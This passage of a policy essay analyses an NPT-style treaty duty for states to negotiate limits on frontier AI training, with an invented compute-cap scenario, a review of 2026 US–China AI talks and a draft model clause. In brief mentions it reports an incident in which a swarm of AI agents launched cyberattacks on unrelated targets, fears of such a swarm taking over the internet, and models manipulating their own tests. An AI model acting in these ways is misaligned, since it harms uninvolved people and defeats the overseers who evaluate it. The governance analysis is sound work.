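It is doubtful that the 1996 reading would apply to AI. The result the judges required was nuclear disarmament, and their conclusion does not mention ending the arms race, which is the only subject that Article IX takes from Article VI. They also drew on fifty years of United Nations resolutions about nuclear weapons, and AI has no comparable history. A lawyer on the other side could point out that Miotti and Wasil borrowed the wording 27 years after the court interpreted it, and that states which adopt familiar words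 usually accept their established meaning. The obvious reply is that the drafters left out the words "bring to a conclusion", which they could have included.

The result would also be harder to recognise than nuclear disarmament, which is complete when no warheads remain and which inspectors can at least try to verify by counting them. An AI arms race might be over when developers stop building more capable systems, when they continue at an agreed pace, or only when governments stop trying to get ahead of each other. Article IX does not define the end of a race, so a state could accept the demanding reading and still argue that a modest limit on the pace of development had met the obligation.

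### An invented example

Suppose State A and State B are the two leading AI states, and both have accepted Article IX in a treaty that sets no limit on training. The largest training run in State B so far used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

- **1 February 2028.** A proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on every training run, starting on 1 January 2029.
- **March, June and September 2028.** B attends three rounds of talks. It calls a cap premature, refuses to discuss any date for one, and offers no alternative.
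- **1 October 2028.** B's national laboratory starts a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times larger than the country's previous record. B does not tell A.
- **4 December 2028.** A has found out and protests at the fourth round. B replies that it has broken no promise and wants the talks to continue.
- **1 March 2029.** With the run complete, B proposes a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP from 2031.

The laboratory uses 500,000 chips, each rated at 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that rate, which gives 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed the run passes A's proposed cap after 29 days, at the end of October, before the next round of talks. By that round, in December, it has reached about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice the cap. The run finishes in late February, after 145 days, and produces the system that A wanted to prevent.

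| What B did | Minimal reading | Demanding reading |
|---|---|---|
| Attended every round | Complies | Complies, but B must also work towards a result |
| Rejected a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP | Lawful | Lawful if B suggests another route |
| Refused to discuss any date, with no alternative | Probably a breach by the third round | A breach |
| Started the larger run | Lawful in itself, but evidence of bad faith | Arguably a breach |
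| Kept the run from A | Lawful in itself, but evidence of bad faith | Arguably a breach |
| Proposed a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP from 2031 | Complies | Doubtful |

Under the minimal reading, B's worst mistake was refusing, in the first three rounds, to discuss any cap at any time. A state may reject 2029 as a starting date or 10²⁷ FLOP as a figure, but B's blanket refusal is close to how Denmark and the Netherlands behaved when they would consider nothing but equidistance. If B had merely said in June that it might accept a cap in 2032, provided that A opened its data centres to inspectors, a court would probably have found that it was negotiating.

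The larger run looks worse to A than the silence about dates, but A would find it harder to challenge. A's lawyers could say that assembling half a million chips takes a long time, so B must have been planning the run while it told A that it was too early to discuss limits. That would suggest B was treating the talks as a formality. B would answer that it never promised to wait and that developers in State A were just as free to train larger systems. Since A needs clear and convincing evidence of bad faith, B might well win.

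Under the demanding reading, A could add that the run made the required result harder to reach, because B now had a finished system to give up and A had a new gap to close. This argument has merit, but in the 1996 opinion the judges did not tell the nuclear powers to stop building weapons while they negotiated, so A would be asking judges to go further for AI than they did for nuclear weapons.

B's final offer would permit a run twice the size of the one it had just completed. The offer is a real change of position, which is all the minimal reading requires. A could object that a cap so far above the largest existing system is not an "effective measure" for ending a race. But even a high cap would give the two governments something to verify and later lower, and a court would hesitate to call the offer bad faith.

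### From the government to the company

Now suppose the run belonged to a private company, and B's government neither ordered it nor paid for it. This is more realistic, because private developers train most of the leading AI models. International law usually treats a company's conduct as the state's own only if the state directs or controls it. B could therefore say that it had not started anything. The company could not be in breach, because Article IX binds only states.

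This defence would last only until the two states reached an agreement. Once B had accepted a cap, it would have to make its companies comply, and it could not use gaps in its own laws as an excuse. B would need legal powers to learn of large runs in advance, refuse permission for them, inspect data centres and order a run to stop. Without these powers, its diplomats would be offering a cap that the government could not enforce.

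The 2023 draft partly addresses the problem. Article IV requires each party to develop and regularly test plans for halting dangerous development, for instance by stopping a training run before or immediately after it crosses the limit. Article XI makes each party responsible for regulating developers within its jurisdiction whose activities could threaten national or global security. But neither article obliges a government to obtain powers to enforce limits still being negotiated.

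In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must consent to a treaty. After the Marshall Islands' defeat in the American courts, a promise to negotiate on AI would probably have no direct effect on companies unless Congress passed further legislation. Good faith probably does not require a president to ask for that legislation before talks begin. But a government that told its partners for years that it had no authority over its developers, and never asked its legislature for any, would be using its own inaction as an excuse. China's government can instruct companies more directly, but foreigners would find it harder to learn whether it had done so.

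Companies can also train models outside their home country. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese users, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A treaty limit would also have to deal with computing power rented abroad. If it bound only the state where the chips are, a developer could rent chips elsewhere. If it bound only the state where the developer is based, that government might have no inspectors at the data centre. Article XI refers to a party's jurisdiction but does not settle which of the two governments has to act.

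### The developers' call for slower progress

Some of the companies that governments would have to bind have themselves asked for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out the most detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He argued for slowing down because progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He also cited what he called the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents had launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

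Other industry leaders agreed within days. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were among those who said development needed to slow down. Altman also said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators, who would have office badges, company laptops and much the same access as employees.

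Those evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan that a company can carry out alone. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Their governments would help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. The United States and other democracies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, with proper attention to verification.

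For this global step, Amodei described agreements of increasing difficulty. The easiest would be for governments to ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves, would be harder still.

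A ban on making biological weapons with AI would be valuable, but it would barely affect the AI race. Compulsory testing might slow releases a little. Only the speed limit would clearly be a measure of the kind Article IX is meant to cover. Amodei argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by moving from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and he compared the idea with Cold War caps on missiles. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because under SALT I both superpowers respected the cap on launchers but fitted more warheads to their missiles. Developers might similarly respond to a limit on one route to better AI by putting more effort into another.

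The developers' statements would not fulfil any government's duty under the clause. Amodei also asks less of governments than Article IX would. He wants coordination with rivals only "to the extent this is possible", whereas a party to the treaty would have to seek talks even with a rival it distrusted. But the statements make it harder for a government to claim that its industry would never accept limits. The companies might accept less in practice than their statements suggest. As the ABC News report points out, they could slow down at any time without a treaty, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards stock market listings, although OpenAI had put its own off for the year.

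In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American law require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and govern the pace of frontier development more generally. It would give the US government many of the powers it would need to keep a promise to another country. It would not prepare the way for a collective pause, which Amodei called "both infeasible and undesirable".

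He also wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. The clause would allow this, because a state may negotiate from a position of strength. China might not find this arrangement attractive. In *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险*, published on 12 November, China Daily (2026) accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China.

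### What the United States and China agreed in September

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. By the end of the visit on 25 September, both governments had agreed to it.

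China's list of eight outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh. The two governments would set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text beside the Chinese one. The two are nearly the same, except that the American text refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and schedules the next exchange "by November 2026" rather than "in November".

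The difference over names could matter more than the difference over dates, which matters only if someone misses a date. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese list uses only "AI". In Miotti and Wasil's draft, superintelligence covers much less than AI in general. If a binding text used one term in English and another in Chinese, a government could argue that the talks covered only systems that did not yet exist.

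The incident channel is still vague. Berkowitz could not establish which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested that in the next round the two countries agree on what counts as a major risk, then decide which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what follows if one of them fails to report one. It also called for more countries to have a voice.

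These arrangements are closer to Article VIII of the 2023 draft, which includes a hotline and a duty to report dangers, than to Article IX. An incident channel helps governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but both can use it faithfully while training larger systems every few months. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the dialogue as a confidence-building measure, not arms control. It is voluntary, has no enforcement or verification, and would not restrain innovation in either country. A dialogue of that kind would be a sensible start under Article IX, but a government that offered nothing more year after year would be failing to negotiate on the article's subject.

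### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue would include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, and that both sides wanted to keep human judgement in command. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue came without a commitment to slow AI development. Trump had given the reason in September, when he and Xi agreed on the alert system. He said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

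Trump was blunter at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. He promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, though he acknowledged that the technology had some bad elements and needed watching, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026). Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting included no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

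Bessent gave a more concrete version the next day. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, but in the same interview he limited this to "major" military actions, without explaining which actions were major. A week later Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Lonergan notes that President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding seems to extend that agreement to other weapons.

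If the two governments put the agreement in writing and found a way to verify it, it could count as a partial measure on the military side of an AI arms race. It would restrict how armed forces use their AI systems but not how capable those systems become. Bessent drew a similar distinction when he said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead.

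The promised next round of the dialogue attracted less attention. On 24 November, a photo caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri 2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. A slip into December could hardly count as an abnormal delay under Article IX. Abiri suggested that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks closer to Article IX, because two governments that agreed on compulsory tests would then have to decide what happens to a system that fails them.

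### How each government's conduct would measure up

Trump's promise to block international rules would be the strongest evidence in a case against the United States, because a government that has decided in advance to reject every limit is not considering any change of position. But the International Court of Justice did not treat inflexible public statements by Greek and Macedonian leaders as proof of bad faith, because their negotiators were still working in earnest. American lawyers could likewise point to Bessent's talks, although those talks were about incidents and testing rather than limits. If China proposed a limit on training and American officials refused to discuss limits of any kind, this defence would fail even on the minimal reading.

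China would find it easier to show willingness. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards for AI, and he repeated the call for coordination in Shenzhen. Such statements would help China's case under the minimal reading, since they suggest that it would come to talks and listen. They are not an offer to slow down. Lonergan notes that AI is central to China's latest five-year plan, which aims for leadership in science and technology. The outcomes China published in September contain no limit on its own developers. Under the demanding reading, China would have to propose a way to end the race or respond to someone else's proposal, and general support for governance would not be enough.

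The new American chip restrictions would be harder to judge. They took effect during a diplomatic exchange and worsened one side's position, the sort of step a standstill would prevent. Without a standstill they would be lawful, and American officials could present them as slowing the race. Chinese officials could reply that the restrictions slow only one competitor and push it to build its own chips. Bessent himself said that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy while it tried to develop a domestic supply.

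Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Article IX would oblige each government to discuss a limit if the other raised the subject, and to send officials afterwards who were allowed to discuss a figure and a date. It would not oblige the two leaders to agree on a limit in Miami, or even to have one ready.

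## What are the objections to such a clause for AI, and can drafting meet them?

Drafting can at least partly meet most of the objections, but nearly every change that does so makes the clause harder for the leading AI states to sign. A promise to negotiate appeals to them mainly because it requires little of them at first. Deadlines, automatic limits, inspections and outside judges would all require more.

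### Talks are too slow

McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that governments took about 25 years after the first nuclear weapons to negotiate the NPT and bring it into force. Diplomats are unlikely to have that long with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow, and notes that in four years models went from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the biggest developers.

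Some treaties, such as the landmine ban, were agreed much faster, and a government can act before talks finish. McNamara suggests a Cold War idea called graduated reciprocation, in which one power takes a voluntary step to reduce risk and keeps pressing others to match it. He thinks the European Union is most likely to try this, because it cares less about military AI than its rivals and a slower race would help it keep up. But a voluntary step by the EU would not slow American or Chinese developers much.

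A deadline is the simplest drafting change, and it should apply to finishing the talks as well as starting them. But states can ignore a deadline if missing it has no consequences. A standstill during the talks, such as a ban on training runs larger than the biggest so far, would add some pressure. It would need its own end date, because otherwise a party that liked the freeze could prolong it by dragging out the talks.

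The more radical option is to start with the limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes as a model the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its parties to research and left binding cuts for later. Finke thinks AI is developing too fast for that order, so he would reverse it, putting restrictions in force immediately and leaving the conditions for relaxing them to later talks.

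Setting a limit at signing and then negotiating over whether to relax it would change who gains from delay. A nuclear-armed state keeps its weapons while talks under Article VI continue, but a leading AI state would stay under the limit during talks and so would have a reason to settle. However, leading states would have to accept a limit when they signed, which a promise to negotiate was meant to let them avoid. States that liked the limit could also stall, so the duty of good faith would have to bind them too.

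A compromise is to cap training runs at the size of the largest so far, but only if talks fail. Suppose developers would otherwise use four times as much computing each year, while better methods let them do three times as much each year with the same computing, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. The cap would then cut yearly growth in the effectiveness of training from twelvefold to threefold, which would slow progress without stopping it. Leading states might accept that more readily than a ban, though growth could exceed threefold if AI itself speeds up research on training methods.

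### AI restraint has no finish line

Restraint on AI has no end point equivalent to zero warheads in nuclear disarmament. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI's strategic value rises continuously with performance, whereas a state either has nuclear weapons or does not. Hardly anyone wants to reduce AI to zero, so a promise to negotiate "restraint" could lead to endless talks about an undefined goal.

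Their article is part of a wider dispute over nuclear analogies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Critics of such comparisons stress that AI has many civilian uses, is hard to detect and comes largely from private companies, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

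The criticism that AI differs from nuclear weapons is weaker against a promise to negotiate than against a copy of the nuclear inspection system. A duty to negotiate concerns how governments behave in talks, and courts have applied it to disputes over railways and the seabed. The differences matter more when drafters decide what the talks should cover and when a limit should end.

Finke examined how earlier agreements, including the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris climate agreement, dealt with their own ending. None set out criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly dealt with members that wanted to leave early. The same gap matters more for AI because a limit on training also holds back medical and economic benefits.

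Finke distinguishes relaxation conditions, which raise a limit, from termination conditions, which end the agreement. He grades them by how accurately they track the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
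| A fixed period ends | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States create a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and preparedness improve enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The most accurate condition is also the hardest of the four to verify. For example, a treaty might raise the limit once a powerful model produces no harmful output under testing. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. The treaty would have to specify who does the testing and for how long.

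Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limit on training. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties cannot agree on them, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A serious weakness is that a state could resume unrestricted training by rejecting every proposal and then refusing the extension. Drafters could instead keep the limit in force until a majority votes to relax it, but a leading state would be reluctant to let other countries decide when its developers could resume.

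It may be easier to agree on when to tighten a limit than on when to lift one. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that governments agree in advance which warning signs should trigger a slowdown or pause. Her examples include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research by itself, models getting better at manipulating their own tests, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. Inspectors could measure computing use from outside a laboratory, but they would need access to a developer's models and records to check for the other two signs.

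The clause should also specify what the parties will do with the extra time a limit gives them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks an extra year or two would now be very valuable if developers used it for safety research. Drafters could therefore set a minimum agenda for the talks: limits on training and automated AI research, verification, shared safety research, and conditions for tightening and relaxing the limits. They could let the parties add to this agenda to address Myrdal's worry about lists.

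### The leaders would keep their lead

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to a study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw the proposal as an attempt to cement American dominance. The NPT, according to the same study, became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb.

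China has grounds for a similar suspicion about AI. Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, argues in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* that democracies must lead in AI, and that the United States and its allies should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. A government with that aim could attend every round of talks and still accept only terms that preserved its advantage. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect China to reject any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place.

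The Cold War precedent may not reassure Beijing either. The Townhall opinion column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts how its writer told a counterpart in Beijing about the nuclear coordination the superpowers built up after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

Countries further behind have mostly asked for access to AI and a say in its rules. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by more than 140 states, on helping developing countries build their AI capabilities. The African Union's AI strategy of the same year is largely about using the technology for development. In 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China and Russia, called for AI governance that is centred on the UN and takes poorer countries'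 needs into account. Canada, a richer middle power, has also sought more independence. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, said in January 2026 that it was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies.

None of these is mainly a demand that the leaders stop. A clause copied from Article VI would therefore address a complaint that many governments have not made, and a counterpart to the NPT's article on sharing civilian technology might appeal to more of them. But promises to share benefits are also hard to enforce, and *Treaty-Following AI* lists their continued enforcement among the main obstacles to AI agreements. A leading state might stop sharing once it no longer needed the others' cooperation.

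One drafting answer is to make the leading states' duties take effect first. For instance, the treaty could require the United States and China to declare their largest data centres before other parties had to accept inspections. In the meantime, a developer could move a large training run to a country without inspectors, so a ban on hosting such runs would have to bind all parties from the start.

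Another option is to let other parties suspend some of their own duties if the leaders miss a deadline. The general law of treaties already allows suspension after a serious breach, but a missed deadline is much easier to prove than bad faith. The threat would put little pressure on the leaders if it came from a country with no AI industry, and more if it came from the Netherlands or Japan, whose companies are important suppliers to the chip industry, though Horowitz and Kahn expect that industry's present concentration to be temporary. Suspension could also make the world less safe if it released states from limits on training, so it would be better to let the other parties withhold money, reports or trade privileges.

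A renewal vote every five years would give the other parties the leverage that NPT members gave up in 1995. But Finke warns that a known expiry date lets companies time their lobbying. Developers who expected the agreement to lapse could also spend its last year preparing for a rapid expansion.

### A rival could talk and keep building

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg argue against bargaining with China over AI. They say American companies would obey an agreement because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese leadership would make sure that its own companies did not. They add that China is behind in AI models and advanced chips, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down while it sped up. They compare the cheating they expect from China with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet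 violations of arms control agreements. In their view, the United States should deny its adversaries the technology and move as fast as it can.

Bessent gave a shorter version on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

Versailles is better evidence against treaties that nobody will enforce than against verification. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that other governments knew Germany was cheating but lacked the will to act. The policy that Dodge and Hochberg favour also depends on knowing where advanced chips go, because the United States has to track chips to keep them from China. The same information would help inspectors, although it would not show what people were using the chips for.

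The argument applies more strongly to limits on AI than to a bare promise to negotiate. If the United States promised only to talk, its developers could keep building, so China would gain nothing by cheating. The danger arises when one side slows down without being able to check whether the other has too.

People who think a pact can work without trust start from the same suspicion. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying makes strategic sense. The Center for American Progress argues that both governments have selfish reasons to prevent a loss of control over AI. The Chinese Communist Party probably fears an American company rushing out a dangerous system more than it fears its own developers, and nationwide chaos caused by a rogue AI could threaten its rule.

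The Center also examines a post from China's state broadcaster that many observers read as a list of conditions for the September talks. One was that Washington first show that American companies are subject to any rules at all. The Center thinks the United States has largely met this condition. American officials had been running a secret licensing system for the most advanced models, and had forced Anthropic to take two models off the market for weeks. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. But a secret system is poor evidence for a foreign government, so a clause could require each leading state to publish the rules it already applies to its developers.

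The main drafting solution is to delay each limit until the parties have tested inspections and technical monitoring and can check compliance. Scher and colleagues also make verification central because the parties would not trust each other, but their agreement imposes its limits without first testing verification. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures and guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that technical tools could let both countries slow down without trusting each other naively.

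This order has a drawback too, because a government that disliked the limit could find fault with every inspection method while its developers remained free to continue. The superpowers' dispute over monitoring underground tests delayed a complete test ban for decades. Inspections can also reveal military or commercial secrets, a problem that *Treaty-Following AI* calls a "security-transparency tradeoff". A study that Hatz discusses found that the United States could share the more complex nuclear safety technologies only where there was a good deal of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

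Drafters could limit the delay by setting a date for a trial at a few declared data centres, then asking independent experts whether the methods had worked. Even if the experts decided they had not, inspectors would by then have declared sites to inspect.

### The leading states will change

The NPT used a cutoff date in 1967 to determine which countries counted as nuclear-weapon states. A similar cutoff for AI would be clear, but the resulting list of leading states would soon be out of date. Finke cites an estimate that American models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A third country could close a gap of that size before a treaty came into force.

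| Way to define a leading AI state | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier developer was based there on a fixed date | Certain from the start | Leaves out states that catch up later |
| A developer there has trained a system above a compute threshold | New states enter automatically | Better methods make the threshold out of date, and states can hide large runs |
| An expert body names it on a list each year | Can follow real capabilities | Governments will dispute each listing |

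If training keeps becoming three times more efficient each year, a system that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in five years. A state could then match the systems that once qualified others as "leading" while staying far below the compute threshold.

A periodically updated list of leading AI states would have a useful precedent. Every year the International Atomic Energy Agency's board designates the members most advanced in nuclear technology for seats on the next board. But a seat is a privilege, and states would want to stay off a list that imposed duties. For example, the 1992 UN climate convention put extra duties on a list of developed countries and allowed additions only with the consent of the country concerned. China has never joined that list, although it became the world's largest emitter.

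An AI treaty could reduce this problem by giving listed states a benefit, such as a seat on the council that sets the limits. It could also name the United States and China and add any other state whose best system is less than a year behind the most capable one. This test would stay current as the technology advances, but it would need agreed measures of capability, and developers could keep their best systems secret to make their country look further behind.

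### Nobody could enforce it

A clause giving the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes would remove the obstacle that kept most of the Marshall Islands' cases from being heard, but the court would still be slow. Argentina sued Uruguay over pulp mills in May 2006 and received a judgment in April 2010. The court can issue temporary orders within weeks, but in that case it refused to order Uruguay to stop construction.

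The leading AI states would probably reject such a clause. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it. China refused to take part in the arbitration that the Philippines brought over the South China Sea, and rejected the 2016 ruling. Even a tribunal that states have accepted can stop working. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members.

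An expert panel would be less threatening and could work faster. It could attend the talks, keep a record, and report whether each leading state had answered proposals and suggested alternatives to those it rejected. The panel could settle these questions of fact in weeks, without deciding whether anyone had acted in bad faith. Its record would also help a complaining state meet the courts' high standard of proof. To prevent a state from blocking the panel's work, the treaty could let the UN Secretary-General fill any vacancy that lasted more than sixty days.

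Governments would be warier of a panel that judged how dangerous AI was than of one that judged only conduct. Finke points out that a state might weigh mass unemployment against the risk of losing control of AI differently from the experts, or be less cautious than they are. It would then see the panel's decision as a limit on its sovereignty, and might refuse to join. A panel that judged only conduct would avoid much of this conflict, but it could not decide when a limit on AI should end.

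Neither a court nor a panel could force a great power to comply. Finke assumes that states would obey an AI agreement mainly to protect their reputations, though he mentions proposals under which each party would hold a key to the others' AI infrastructure and could halt development by withholding it. Such keys would provide real enforcement, but states would find them much harder to accept than anything in Article VI, because a rival could shut down their most valuable computers.

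### Would a weak clause be worse than none?

A weak clause could do harm by giving leading states a respectable way to postpone limits, since they could answer every demand for a cap by pointing to the talks. Dodge and Hochberg go further and call international frameworks for AI governance "a diversion at best". They disclose in a footnote that an AI model largely wrote the section containing that phrase and that they edited it. Horowitz and Kahn object on more practical grounds that work on nuclear-style schemes takes time away from technical standards and industry-specific rules, which they think are more likely to succeed.

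The opposite view is that talks keep a demand alive until governments are ready to act on it. The Center for American Progress wants other countries, companies and campaigners to continue the dialogue even if Washington and Beijing will not engage seriously, and cites the climate movement as a model. Its argument is about dialogue in general, but a treaty promise would serve the same purpose better because new governments would inherit it. The promise in the Biological Weapons Convention to negotiate on chemical weapons may have helped a little in this way.

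Which view is right depends mostly on what the clause replaces. If leading states were about to accept a limit, it would be a serious mistake to offer them a promise to negotiate instead. In late 2026 neither the United States nor China is offering to limit its own developers, so the clause has little to replace. The risk would rise if an accident made governments willing to act, because a promise to talk would be an easy substitute for a limit. Drafters can reduce that risk by stating that the clause does not justify delaying any other measure.

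### A model clause

The following text is the author's illustration and does not come from any existing draft. It assumes a treaty that already sets up an independent expert panel.

> 1. The leading AI states shall open negotiations within 60 days after this treaty enters into force. They shall aim to conclude, within twelve months, an agreement on limits to frontier training and automated AI research, on verification, and on the conditions for tightening or lifting the limits.
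> 2. Within six months, each leading AI state shall declare its largest data centres and training runs and admit inspectors to check them.
> 3. If no agreement is in force after twelve months, and the panel finds that inspectors can detect violations, no leading AI state shall permit a training run larger than the largest that any of them has declared. This limit shall lapse after two years unless two thirds of the parties vote to renew it.
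> 4. The leading AI states are the United States, China and any other state whose most capable system is, according to the panel's yearly review, less than twelve months behind the world's best.
> 5. The panel shall attend the negotiations and report every six months on whether each leading AI state has answered proposals and offered alternatives to those it rejected. If one has not, other parties may suspend their financial and reporting duties, but not their limits on training.
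> 6. Nothing in this article justifies delaying other safety measures.

The United States would probably refuse paragraph 3. Trump has promised to block international regulation of AI, and the cap would let Chinese developers catch up with the largest American run while American developers waited. A separate cap for each country, set at its own largest run, would prevent that, but China would refuse it because it would keep China in second place.

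China would probably also resist paragraph 2, because inspectors could learn how many advanced chips it has and where it got them. American officials might have similar worries about data centres that do military work. Both governments could probably accept paragraph 1 if it referred to "measures" instead of "limits", which would bring it close to the wording of Article VI.

India, France and the United Kingdom might object to paragraph 4, since the success of a national developer could place new duties on them without their consent. Russia would probably oppose the two-thirds vote, since it has relied heavily on the consensus rule in the talks on autonomous weapons. Most developing countries could accept all six paragraphs without giving up much, but many would ask for a seventh that gave them access to the technology.
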